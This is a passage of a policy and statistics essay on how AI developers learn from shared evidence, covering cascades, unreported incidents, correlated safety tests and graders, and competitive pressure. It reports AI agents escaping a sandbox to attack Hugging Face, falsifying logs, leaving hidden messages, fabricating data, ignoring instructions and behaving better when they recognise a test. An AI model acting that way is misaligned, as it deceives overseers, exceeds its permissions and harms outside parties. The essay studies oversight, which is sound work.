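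As with confounding, later choices repeat earlier evidence. Suppose every choice reveals exactly what a person believes. Four people choose first, each using one private signal. Four more then choose, each combining those four signals with a new one. If the next person adds up all eight choices, each of the original signals counts five times, once directly and four times through the second group. To count every signal once, that person should add up the second group's choices and subtract three times the sum of the first group's. This gives the first group's choices negative weight, which participants rarely did.

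People also follow their own information too often, as Weizsäcker's (2010) meta-study found in experiments where participants chose one after another. Later research with more data found a smaller bias, and De Filippis and colleagues (2022) found the bias only when people's own information conflicted with what others had done. In Evdokimov and Garfagnini's (2020) experiment with pairs, seeing the other person's choices did not significantly affect accuracy.

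If AI developers behave like these participants, a developer whose own tests found no problem might dismiss a rival's warning too easily. It might also count five reassuring verdicts as independent when all five rest on the same earlier assessment. Publishing the evidence would help with both mistakes, because the developer could see how strong the warning was and whether the reassuring verdicts relied on the same evidence.

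### Evidence first, verdict later

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so the field first needs far more concrete evidence. Publication would also let outside scientists judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

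Cotra also doubts that private channels can replace publication. She writes that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, socially and legally, and that companies learn about one another's work mainly from public documents. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they study rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports, but that these often lack the practical detail needed to copy a method. The Frontier Model Forum gives a more positive account of its private exchange. Both accounts may be right, because a jailbreak is much easier to explain in a message than a way of training or monitoring a model.

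Publishing all the evidence before anyone announces a verdict would also prevent the order of announcements from affecting the result. Suppose developers A, B and C instead announce their verdicts in turn, each taking account of the earlier ones. If C goes last, A and B have already announced "safe", but C's evidence is strong enough for it to dissent, so the result is two to one for "safe". If C goes first and announces "dangerous", A sees odds of 4.4 to 1 in favour of danger. Its own draws reduce these to 1.9 to 1, so it also announces "dangerous". B then does the same, and the same 60 balls produce a unanimous verdict of "dangerous".

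In *Learning Through Imitation*, people interpreted evidence better when they could also see what others had concluded from it, which is a reason not to withhold conclusions for long. Unless it has an urgent warning to give, a developer could publish its results and transcripts, give other teams a week or two to write down their own conclusions, and then add its own. Teams would still benefit from comparing conclusions, and the first would be less likely to sway the rest, though the experiment did not test this order.

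Changing the order does not help when a company never publishes its evidence, and METR's reviews suggest that unpublished evidence is the larger problem. Even the METR report that Cotra offers as a good example included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a company could show it to two evaluators separately and have each write down a probability before seeing the other's. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, so it could try this wherever their expertise overlaps. Other developers would still not see the evidence, but they would learn how strong each evaluator thought it was and whether the two agreed.

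## Which incidents and test results go unreported

When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, METR could still publish a table showing that something was missing. When a developer doesn't report an incident at all, readers have no such sign. They may be misled if they take the published reports for the whole record, even if every report is true.

Suppose a developer draws ten balls from the dangerous urn, six red and four white, and publishes all four whites but only one red. A competitor who thinks there were only five draws puts the odds at 1.5^3, or about 3.4 to 1, in favour of safety. If it saw all ten draws, it would put them at 2.25 to 1 in favour of danger. The competitor reaches the wrong conclusion even though the published results are true and its arithmetic is correct.

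### What silence is worth

Incidents raise the same problem, because there are no reports in most months and readers have to decide what that means. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of a serious event in a given month if the hazard is high and a 5% chance if it is low. Six developers report no events that month. If they always report such events, the chance that none of the six reports one is 0.7^6, or 12%, when the hazard is high, and 0.95^6, or 74%, when it is low. A reader who started from even odds should now put the chance of a high hazard at about 14%.

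If developers report only one event in five, each has a 6% chance of reporting something when the hazard is high and a 1% chance when it is low. The chance that none of the six reports anything is then 69% if the hazard is high and 94% if it is low. Hearing nothing from all six therefore lowers the chance that the hazard is high only to about 42%, but a reader who wrongly assumes full reporting would still put that chance at 14%.

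The error grows as more months pass without a report. After three such months, that reader puts the chance of a high hazard at 0.4%, when the correct figure is 28%. If the hazard is high and one event in five is reported, a three-month run without reports happens about a third of the time.

A reader who assumes full reporting also reacts too weakly when a report does come. If one developer reports an event and the other five report nothing, this reader takes the five silences as evidence of a low hazard and puts the chance of a high hazard at 57%, when it should be 82%.

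Readers who know the reporting rate can avoid both errors, but they still learn slowly. They need almost six months without a report to learn as much as they would from one such month under full reporting. So withholding slows learning for everyone, but it creates false confidence only in readers who don't account for it. That confidence could become permanent if it led developers to stop looking for the danger.

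Nobody knows the reporting rate, which depends on how often developers notice an event and how often they disclose it. If they noticed half of all events and disclosed 40% of those, they would report one in five. If they disclosed every event they noticed but still noticed only half, a month without reports would lower the chance of a high hazard to 31%, not 14%. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were ordinary production faults, and a model that hides its tracks would presumably be harder to catch.

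### What developers must report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
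- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

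Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state does not have to publish what it receives. A report needs little more than a date and a short summary, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The law firm O'Melveny explains that large developers must also regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and that they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

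New York's RAISE Act originally tied reporting to much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Its final version adopts California's definition, as does Illinois's SB 315, so none of the three laws covers anything outside California's four categories.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without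 undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds specific deadlines. For example, developers have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside system.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

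### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in July 2026 and shut it down without help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days after Hugging Face had stopped it. OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection on 21 July.

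During those five days, other developers could reasonably have classified the attack as criminal misuse, and only OpenAI could tell them that it was evidence about loss of control. If the agents had attacked a victim with poorer monitoring, there might have been no announcement on 16 July.

At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, California's reporting law. Nobody was killed or injured, which ruled out three of the law's four categories of reportable incident. The fourth is deception, and Arnold and Llerena examined each of its conditions.

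The models might have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but the public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide this. The exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited financial damage and no physical harm.

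METR's investigators later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that deception occurred. But that finding came out in late August, after the hearing. Arnold and Llerena had already objected that a developer is expected under the law to know, before reporting, what the report is supposed to help establish.

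According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI restricted the voluntary investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Rivals therefore learned a good deal about how the agents behaved, but much less about which of OpenAI's precautions had failed and might also fail for them.

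OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

### Six incidents with no outside witness

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
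- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code repositories for leaked access keys, and fabricated earnings data when it could not get the real figures.
- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in supposedly separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board.
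- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services so that others could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files.

The earliest of these incidents dates from October 2025, so OpenAI said nothing about it for about eleven months. Anyone who took that silence as evidence during the winter made the mistake described in the six-developer example. At least three of the incidents seem to have stayed within OpenAI's own systems or left little trace outside them, so no victim was likely to expose them. Public records of AI incidents therefore probably overrepresent break-ins and underrepresent cases of models quietly deceiving their developers.

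OpenAI also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag one, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will take up to six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure, and up to 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will usually involve third parties, take longer. OpenAI may issue a notice before it has finished investigating, but legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who think OpenAI has wrongly kept an incident private can appeal to senior leadership.

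This is better than waiting for a victim to speak up, but the slowest track covers cases like Hugging Face, where other companies most need a warning. OpenAI also still decides what counts as an incident. Reuters had recently connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking at the time, and it is not among the six.

Other developers' silence is even harder to interpret. In July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that this did not mean there had been none at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. By September, Meta had also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems.

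### Reasons for keeping quiet

A developer that reports an accident gives evidence to regulators and anyone who might sue. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and members of Congress demanded OpenAI's records. Arnold and Llerena note that companies volunteering information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

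Developers also worry that disclosure would help competitors and attackers. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and publishing the flaw before it was fixed would have been reckless. That justifies withholding the technical details for a while, but it is a much weaker reason to conceal the escape.

Antitrust law is the reason companies give most publicly for not sharing incidents and test results. In the United States, competitors that exchange information or agree to limit what they sell risk prosecution and private lawsuits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that companies' lawyers won't let researchers simply contact their counterparts at a rival, and that official advice on a particular plan often takes months. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines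 on collaboration between competitors, making the lawyers' job harder.

The article's clearest example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made the forum's members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The article was written by advocates who had drafted their own legislative proposal and advised on the bill they recommend. They concede that some sharing about AI security is presumably legal already.

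Antitrust law only partly explains why companies leave incidents and test results unreported. It is mainly a concern when rivals talk privately or act together, so it gives a company little reason to hide an accident from a regulator or the public.

### The antitrust bill

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about six kinds of AI security risk. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, theft by hostile states, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down.

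The exemption covers information exchanged to evaluate or test for such risks, so it seems to include tests that found nothing, which don't fit well into the Frontier Model Forum's categories. Companies could also agree to delay a model's training or release if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

In court, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce these risks. Recipients would need internal controls on how they used the information, and the exemption for sharing would not cover price or cost information. Even an honest arrangement could be stopped if the attorney general showed that it was likely to increase the risks overall.

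The bill had not become law by mid-October. The tracking site wtfvote.us lists it as S. 5105, in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its supporters had also tried a faster route through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in it at an earlier stage. But the defence bill had passed only the full House and a Senate committee when Cooper and Burke (2026) reviewed it in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. In September, Claims Journal said the odds were slim that Congress would pass any AI proposal by the end of the year.

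OpenAI belongs to the Forum, so its view that it needs no waiver to work with rivals on safety is hard to reconcile with Meserole's testimony, though the two may have had different activities in mind. OpenAI's view is more convincing for incident reports than for joint pauses. Telling a rival how a model escaped does little to restrict competition, but agreeing with a rival to delay a release restricts it directly, and Just Security warns that courts might treat such an agreement as illegal whatever its purpose.

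The bill would permit sharing but not require it. Senator Schiff's office (2026) quotes a supporter, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If the bill passed and companies still stayed silent, that would suggest liability and competition had been the larger obstacles.

### Would a broader duty to report help?

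GovAI's September brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. With these two changes, mandatory reporting would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face attack. The Frontier Model Forum argued in May, two months before the attack, that reporting duties this broad discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily.

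The Forum's warning is plausible, but the effect would have to be very large to leave outsiders with fewer reports. Suppose developers now voluntarily report one serious event in five. Suppose also that a new law covers half of all serious events, developers obey it 80% of the time, and their lawyers stop every voluntary report. Two events in five would still be reported, twice as many as before. If six developers reported nothing, the chance of a high hazard would fall to 34% instead of 42%, so silence would be somewhat more informative.

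The number of reports does not reflect how detailed they are, though. A voluntary account may include transcripts and an analysis of what went wrong, while the state laws require little more than a date and a summary. If brief notices to an official replaced detailed messages between safety teams, developers could learn less from twice as many reports. The Forum's objection is therefore strongest against a duty to file notices that then stay in a state office. GovAI's proposals include following up on developers' plans to fix failures and ensuring that the lessons reach the whole industry.

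The Forum also worries that short deadlines force companies to report before they understand what happened. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full report later, which is close to what OpenAI now says it may do voluntarily. They would ask for only light reports on a wide range of events and reserve heavier requirements for serious ones, which should also limit the excessive paperwork the Forum fears.

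Of GovAI's recommendations, the Hugging Face case best supports independent investigation, because OpenAI could set the terms of the inquiry into its own accident. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. Such an agency would need records, so GovAI wants rules on what data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it.

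GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. If the protection only stopped plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, Hugging Face could still sue with evidence from its own logs. If it also removed liability for the accident, a careless developer could avoid being sued by reporting quickly. The narrower protection seems clearly better, though it would leave companies with more to fear from reporting.

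Neither version would do much about competition, because a safe harbour does not protect a company from embarrassment in front of its customers. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, which would help. Suppose the six developers in the example jointly published the total number of serious events they had noticed each month, even when it was zero. No company would have to name itself or describe a vulnerability, and an outside auditor could check the count. Readers would still have to allow for events that nobody noticed, but they would no longer have to guess how many the developers had kept to themselves.

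## Whether the developers' tests are independent

Even if every developer reported every incident and test result, they would probably learn less than one might expect from the number of results. Six results provide six times as much evidence as one only if their errors are independent. If a test cannot detect a certain failure, six clean results from it provide no more evidence about that failure than one does.

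### How many tests are six tests worth?

Take n tests whose errors all have the same variance, σ², and let c be the correlation between the errors of any two. Good tests of the same danger should give similar results, so agreement is not a problem in itself. The problem is that the tests may be wrong in the same direction at the same time. The average of the n results has a variance of

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)c).

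The average of m independent tests has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent tests that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

The table applies this to six developers that each run the earlier bell-curve test once. A lone developer would get that test wrong 31% of the time.

| Correlation between errors (c) | Six developers count as | Their chance of error | Any number of developers counts as at most |
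|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 11% | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3 | 19% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 26% | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 31% | 1 |

The limit in the last column is 1/c. Each test's error has a part that all the tests share, with variance cσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − c)σ². Averaging n results shrinks the private parts' contribution to (1 − c)σ²/n, because they tend to cancel. The shared part is the same in every result, so it doesn't cancel. However many developers join, the variance of the average never falls below cσ², which is the variance of an average of 1/c independent tests.

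Developers that ignore the correlation will also be too confident. Suppose the six scores average exactly what a safe model would score. If the tests were independent, the odds that the model is safe would be 20 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the correct odds are 2.4 to 1, so a developer that is 95% sure the model is safe should be 70% sure.

If the shared error changes with each monthly round of tests, six developers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 learn 1.7 times as fast as one and eventually reach the right answer. If the same flaw distorts every round, further tests only make them more confident in a wrong answer, and the mistake lasts until somebody tests in a different way.

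### Tests that spread from one developer to another

Sharing can itself make developers' findings correlated, because they share tests as well as results. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange collections of jailbreaks and have used their agreement to prepare common evaluation datasets. Others also use Anthropic's testing tool, Petri. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer, AISI followed up by putting eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated hacking challenges, using its version of Petri and Claude Opus 5 as the "auditor" model that runs the scenarios (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). If Opus 5 tends to make simulations unrealistic in a particular way, the results for OpenAI's models will have the same fault as those for Anthropic's.

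Suppose any one test design has a 20% chance of missing a certain kind of failure. If six developers use the same design, there is a 20% chance that they all miss it. If one of them switches to an independent design, the chance falls to 4%. Six independent designs would lower it to less than one in 10,000, so most of the reduction comes from the first developer to use a different design.

A widely shared test may also stop measuring safety accurately. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models scored as safer on safety tests after training on artificial documents about how evaluations are designed, without writing that they suspected they were being tested. Published descriptions of a test could have the same effect if developers accidentally included them in training data. Every developer that trained on the same public text would then see its scores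 improve, whether or not its models had become safer.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Developers often use AI models to grade test results, since there are too many transcripts for people to read. Two studies from 2025 suggest that using a competitor's model as the grader reduces bias less than one would expect.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often models gave the same answers than their accuracy alone would produce. Nine models then graded other models' answers without an answer key. Graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This was partly because more accurate models are also more alike, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller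 Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The researchers also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

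Researchers have since applied the formula for correlated tests to panels of AI graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared how nine models from seven families classified the relationship between pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, so adding the other eight models barely improved accuracy.

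In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on a different task, which was to choose the better of two responses. They found stronger correlations among three leading models from different companies.

| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a general dataset (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
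| The same three on a safety dataset (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five weaker open ones on the general dataset (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The mixed panel did well on this measure because the leading models and the weaker open models had few errors in common, but it was not always more accurate. On the general dataset, where the three leading models were each right about 92% of the time, their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On the safety dataset, where they were each right only 71% of the time, their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the mixed panel. Combining graders that make different errors therefore seems most useful when the best graders are still unreliable.

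Adding graders without considering what each contributes does little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models counted as only about two by the same measure. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker ones could make the errors more diverse and slightly improve accuracy.

None of these tasks involved reading a long transcript for signs of sabotage, and grading is only one step in a safety test. The correlation between two developers' complete tests may therefore be well below 0.56. Still, the studies give reason to doubt that graders from different companies are independent. If the correlation between complete tests were as high as 0.56, six developers' tests would count as 1.6 independent ones.

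### Models that recognise a test

Developers can choose different tests and graders and still all be misled if their models recognise the tests and behave better than they would in ordinary use.

In AISI's 100 simulated challenges, the models had a legitimate target to hack, and AISI recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated third party instead. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models also mentioned much more often in their reasoning that their alignment might be being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the lower rates meant that Anthropic had made the newer models safer or just that the models had become better at recognising tests.

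Models from several companies are getting better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Because the models were asked to identify tests, the results don't show how often they think about tests unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

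Evidence is mixed on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% when it did not. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test, but the study concluded that suspicion did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to follow a hazardous instruction, and followed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one study in which stated suspicion had little effect on what models did, and two in which it made them act more safely.

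Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test half the time, developers will measure a failure rate of 10%. If a later version suspects a test 90% of the time, they will measure 2%, although its behaviour in ordinary use has not improved. If six developers with models like the later version pool 1,000 test runs each, they will be confident that the failure rate is between about 1.6% and 2.4%, when the rate in ordinary use is 20%. Each developer will see its own scores improve from one version to the next, and may take the others' improvement as confirmation that its own is real.

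Developers could all make this mistake because they train models in similar ways. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites research in which models more often mentioned being tested after reinforcement learning, even when the training was only meant to make them more capable. Such training could produce the same error at every company, even if none of them shared tests.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 wrongly said that the person it was attacking was simulated.

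In the six-developer example, excluding the runs in which a model expressed suspicion would reveal the true rate of 20%. This works only if models write down their suspicions, which they do not always do.

### Does one developer's result apply to another's model?

So far, the errors have been in the tests. The models also differ, so even an accurate result for Claude may not hold for GPT.

AISI tested this directly by recreating the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Seven models each took over from Mythos 5 just as it was about to submit its malicious code. Six of them, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack even when they had enough information to conclude, if asked, that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not. This is good evidence that a failure at one company can be worth looking for at another.

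The failure rate transfers much less well. In the 100 separate challenges, OpenAI's models delivered malicious code in 0% to 32% of runs, and Anthropic's in 0% to 60%. Models from the same company therefore differed at least as much as the two companies did. GPT-5.5 was the OpenAI model that scored 0%, although it had often continued the attack that Mythos 5 began. When it held back in the challenges, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, not the harm it might do, so its rate might have been higher against an easier target.

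Test methods may not transfer between models either. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that questions chosen because they revealed one model's ability to recognise tests could do little better than chance at revealing it in another. If a developer borrows such questions and finds nothing, its model may still have this ability, because the questions may not suit that model.

Suppose the true scores of two companies' models typically differ by twice the random error of one test. A single result from the rival's model is then worth only a fifth of a result from the developer's own model. Even 100 results from the rival's model are worth less than a quarter of one from the developer's own, because repeating the test reduces the random error but leaves the difference between the models unknown.

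Pooling results is more useful when developers' models are alike, because one developer's results are then better evidence about another's model, but less useful when their tests have the same faults. Developers would therefore learn most by running different tests on similar models.

### Do shared results lead developers to test less?

Testing takes money and time, and a developer that can read its rivals' results may decide to do less of it. Roberto Burguet and Xavier Vives analysed this problem in *Social Learning and Costly Information Acquisition* (2000). The more people can learn from public information, the less each gains by gathering their own.

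Suppose a developer expects to lose 10,000/T from acting on an imprecise estimate, where T is the number of test results it can see, and each test costs 1. Working alone, it minimises its total expected cost, 10,000/T + T, by running 100 tests. Each test beyond that costs more than it saves.

Suppose six such developers share all their results, and every result is equally useful to all of them. Each still finds another test worthwhile only if the pool contains fewer than 100, so the six run 100 tests between them, or about 17 each. Each developer spends a sixth as much on testing as it would alone and learns the same amount. If they took account of the benefit to all six, they would run about 245 tests in total.

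In this example, a larger group learns no faster, even though everyone shares all the evidence. If developers overestimate the value of their rivals' results, they learn more slowly than they would without sharing. Suppose a rival's result is worth half as much as one's own. A developer that doesn't realise this runs 17 tests and reads the results of 83 others, which gives it the equivalent of 58 of its own tests. Alone, it would have had 100. If all six developers understood the discount, each would run about 29 tests and have the equivalent of 100.

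In a later economic model, *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris found that players have a reason to experiment less, because they can rely on one another's experiments, but also a reason to experiment more now, because a good result may encourage the others to continue experimenting. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005), Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps still found too little experimentation in the main equilibria they studied.

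No one seems to have published a measurement of whether AI developers test less when they can see rivals' results. It would help to compare how much each member of the Frontier Model Forum tested before and after the sharing agreement, but the companies have not published those figures.

In the Mythos 5 incident, sharing led to more work. Anthropic and AISI exchanged findings while each did its own analysis. AISI also tested other companies' models for the same behaviour and gave METR the transcripts for a third review. But this result was alarming, and the economic argument applies mainly to reassuring ones. If sharing a reassuring result led others to run fewer tests, that would be hard to notice, because organisations rarely announce the tests they decide not to run.

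Developers probably can't rely on rivals for routine tests of a new model, because failure rates differ so much between models. They can more easily rely on rivals for work that benefits everyone, such as inventing a new kind of test or finding out why a failure happens. A developer that adopts a rival's method avoids repeating that work, but the method will tend to miss the same kinds of failure for both developers.

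### Common tests or different ones?

Common standards make scores comparable and can also save effort. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that separate efforts to manage AI risks may duplicate work and create confusion about which practices to follow.

Whether a common test is better depends on the question. Suppose every result contains random noise with a variance of 1, and every test design has a fixed, unknown bias, also with a variance of 1. If two models take the same test, its bias affects both scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference between the scores then has a variance of 2, compared with 4 if the models take different tests.

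In estimating how large a danger is across six similar models, the advantage is reversed. With six different tests, both the noise and the biases partly cancel, and the average has a variance of 2/6, or 0.33. With a common test only the noise does, and the variance is 1/6 + 1, or 1.17. The different tests are 3.5 times as precise. (The common test corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 in the table, where six developers count as 1.7.)

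A regulator comparing the risk of two models should therefore prefer a common test, but developers checking whether their safeguards would work at all need tests that differ from one another. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed could serve both purposes by having each developer run one common test and at least one it designed without seeing the others'. The body could still standardise how developers report the results of their own tests, including the number of runs and the share in which the model appeared to detect that it was being tested.

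To weigh the combined results, readers would also need an estimate of how correlated the tests' errors are. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate AI graders are and which mistakes they share. Developers could have experts label a few hundred transcripts, including some from models deliberately trained to misbehave, and run every company's grader on them. They would have to keep the set out of their training data and replace it once models began to recognise it.

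## How competition changes what is learned and what is done with it

The groupthink theorem and most other results on social learning assume that nobody gains or loses from what others do, which isn't true of AI developers. A developer that waits while its rivals release their models may lose customers and investors, so it may release a model that its own tests gave it reason to delay.

### What a release is worth in a race

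Suppose each developer draws one ball from the urn, and releases its model if the ball is white. A release is then as informative as a white ball, and multiplies the odds of safety by 1.5. Now suppose half the developers are under so much commercial pressure that they release whatever they draw, and outsiders can't tell which half. The chance that a given developer releases is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 with the safe urn, and
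0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 with the dangerous one.

A release now multiplies the odds of safety by only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, so about three releases provide as much evidence as one white ball. A decision to hold back still provides as much evidence as one red ball, because only a developer that acts on its evidence would hold back. In a race, a delay is therefore stronger evidence than a release, unless developers also delay for commercial reasons such as a shortage of chips.

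When developers are under pressure to release, a rational observer has less reason to copy them. In the earlier cascade, two releases in a row were enough to make the third developer ignore a red ball. Here it takes four, so developers rely on their own tests for longer, but this does not make up for the lost information. If the urn is dangerous, the developers that are free to choose end up in a wrong cascade of releases 38% of the time, compared with 31% without the pressure. If they ignored one another, each would have a 40% chance of error.

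An observer who overlooks the pressure does much worse. Suppose the urn is the dangerous one and ten developers decide without seeing one another's choices. Typically, seven release and three delay. An observer who allows for the pressure then puts the chance of danger at 57%, while one who treats each release as a white ball and each delay as a red one puts it at 16%. With 70 releases and 30 delays, the first observer puts the chance at 94% and the second puts it below one in ten million.

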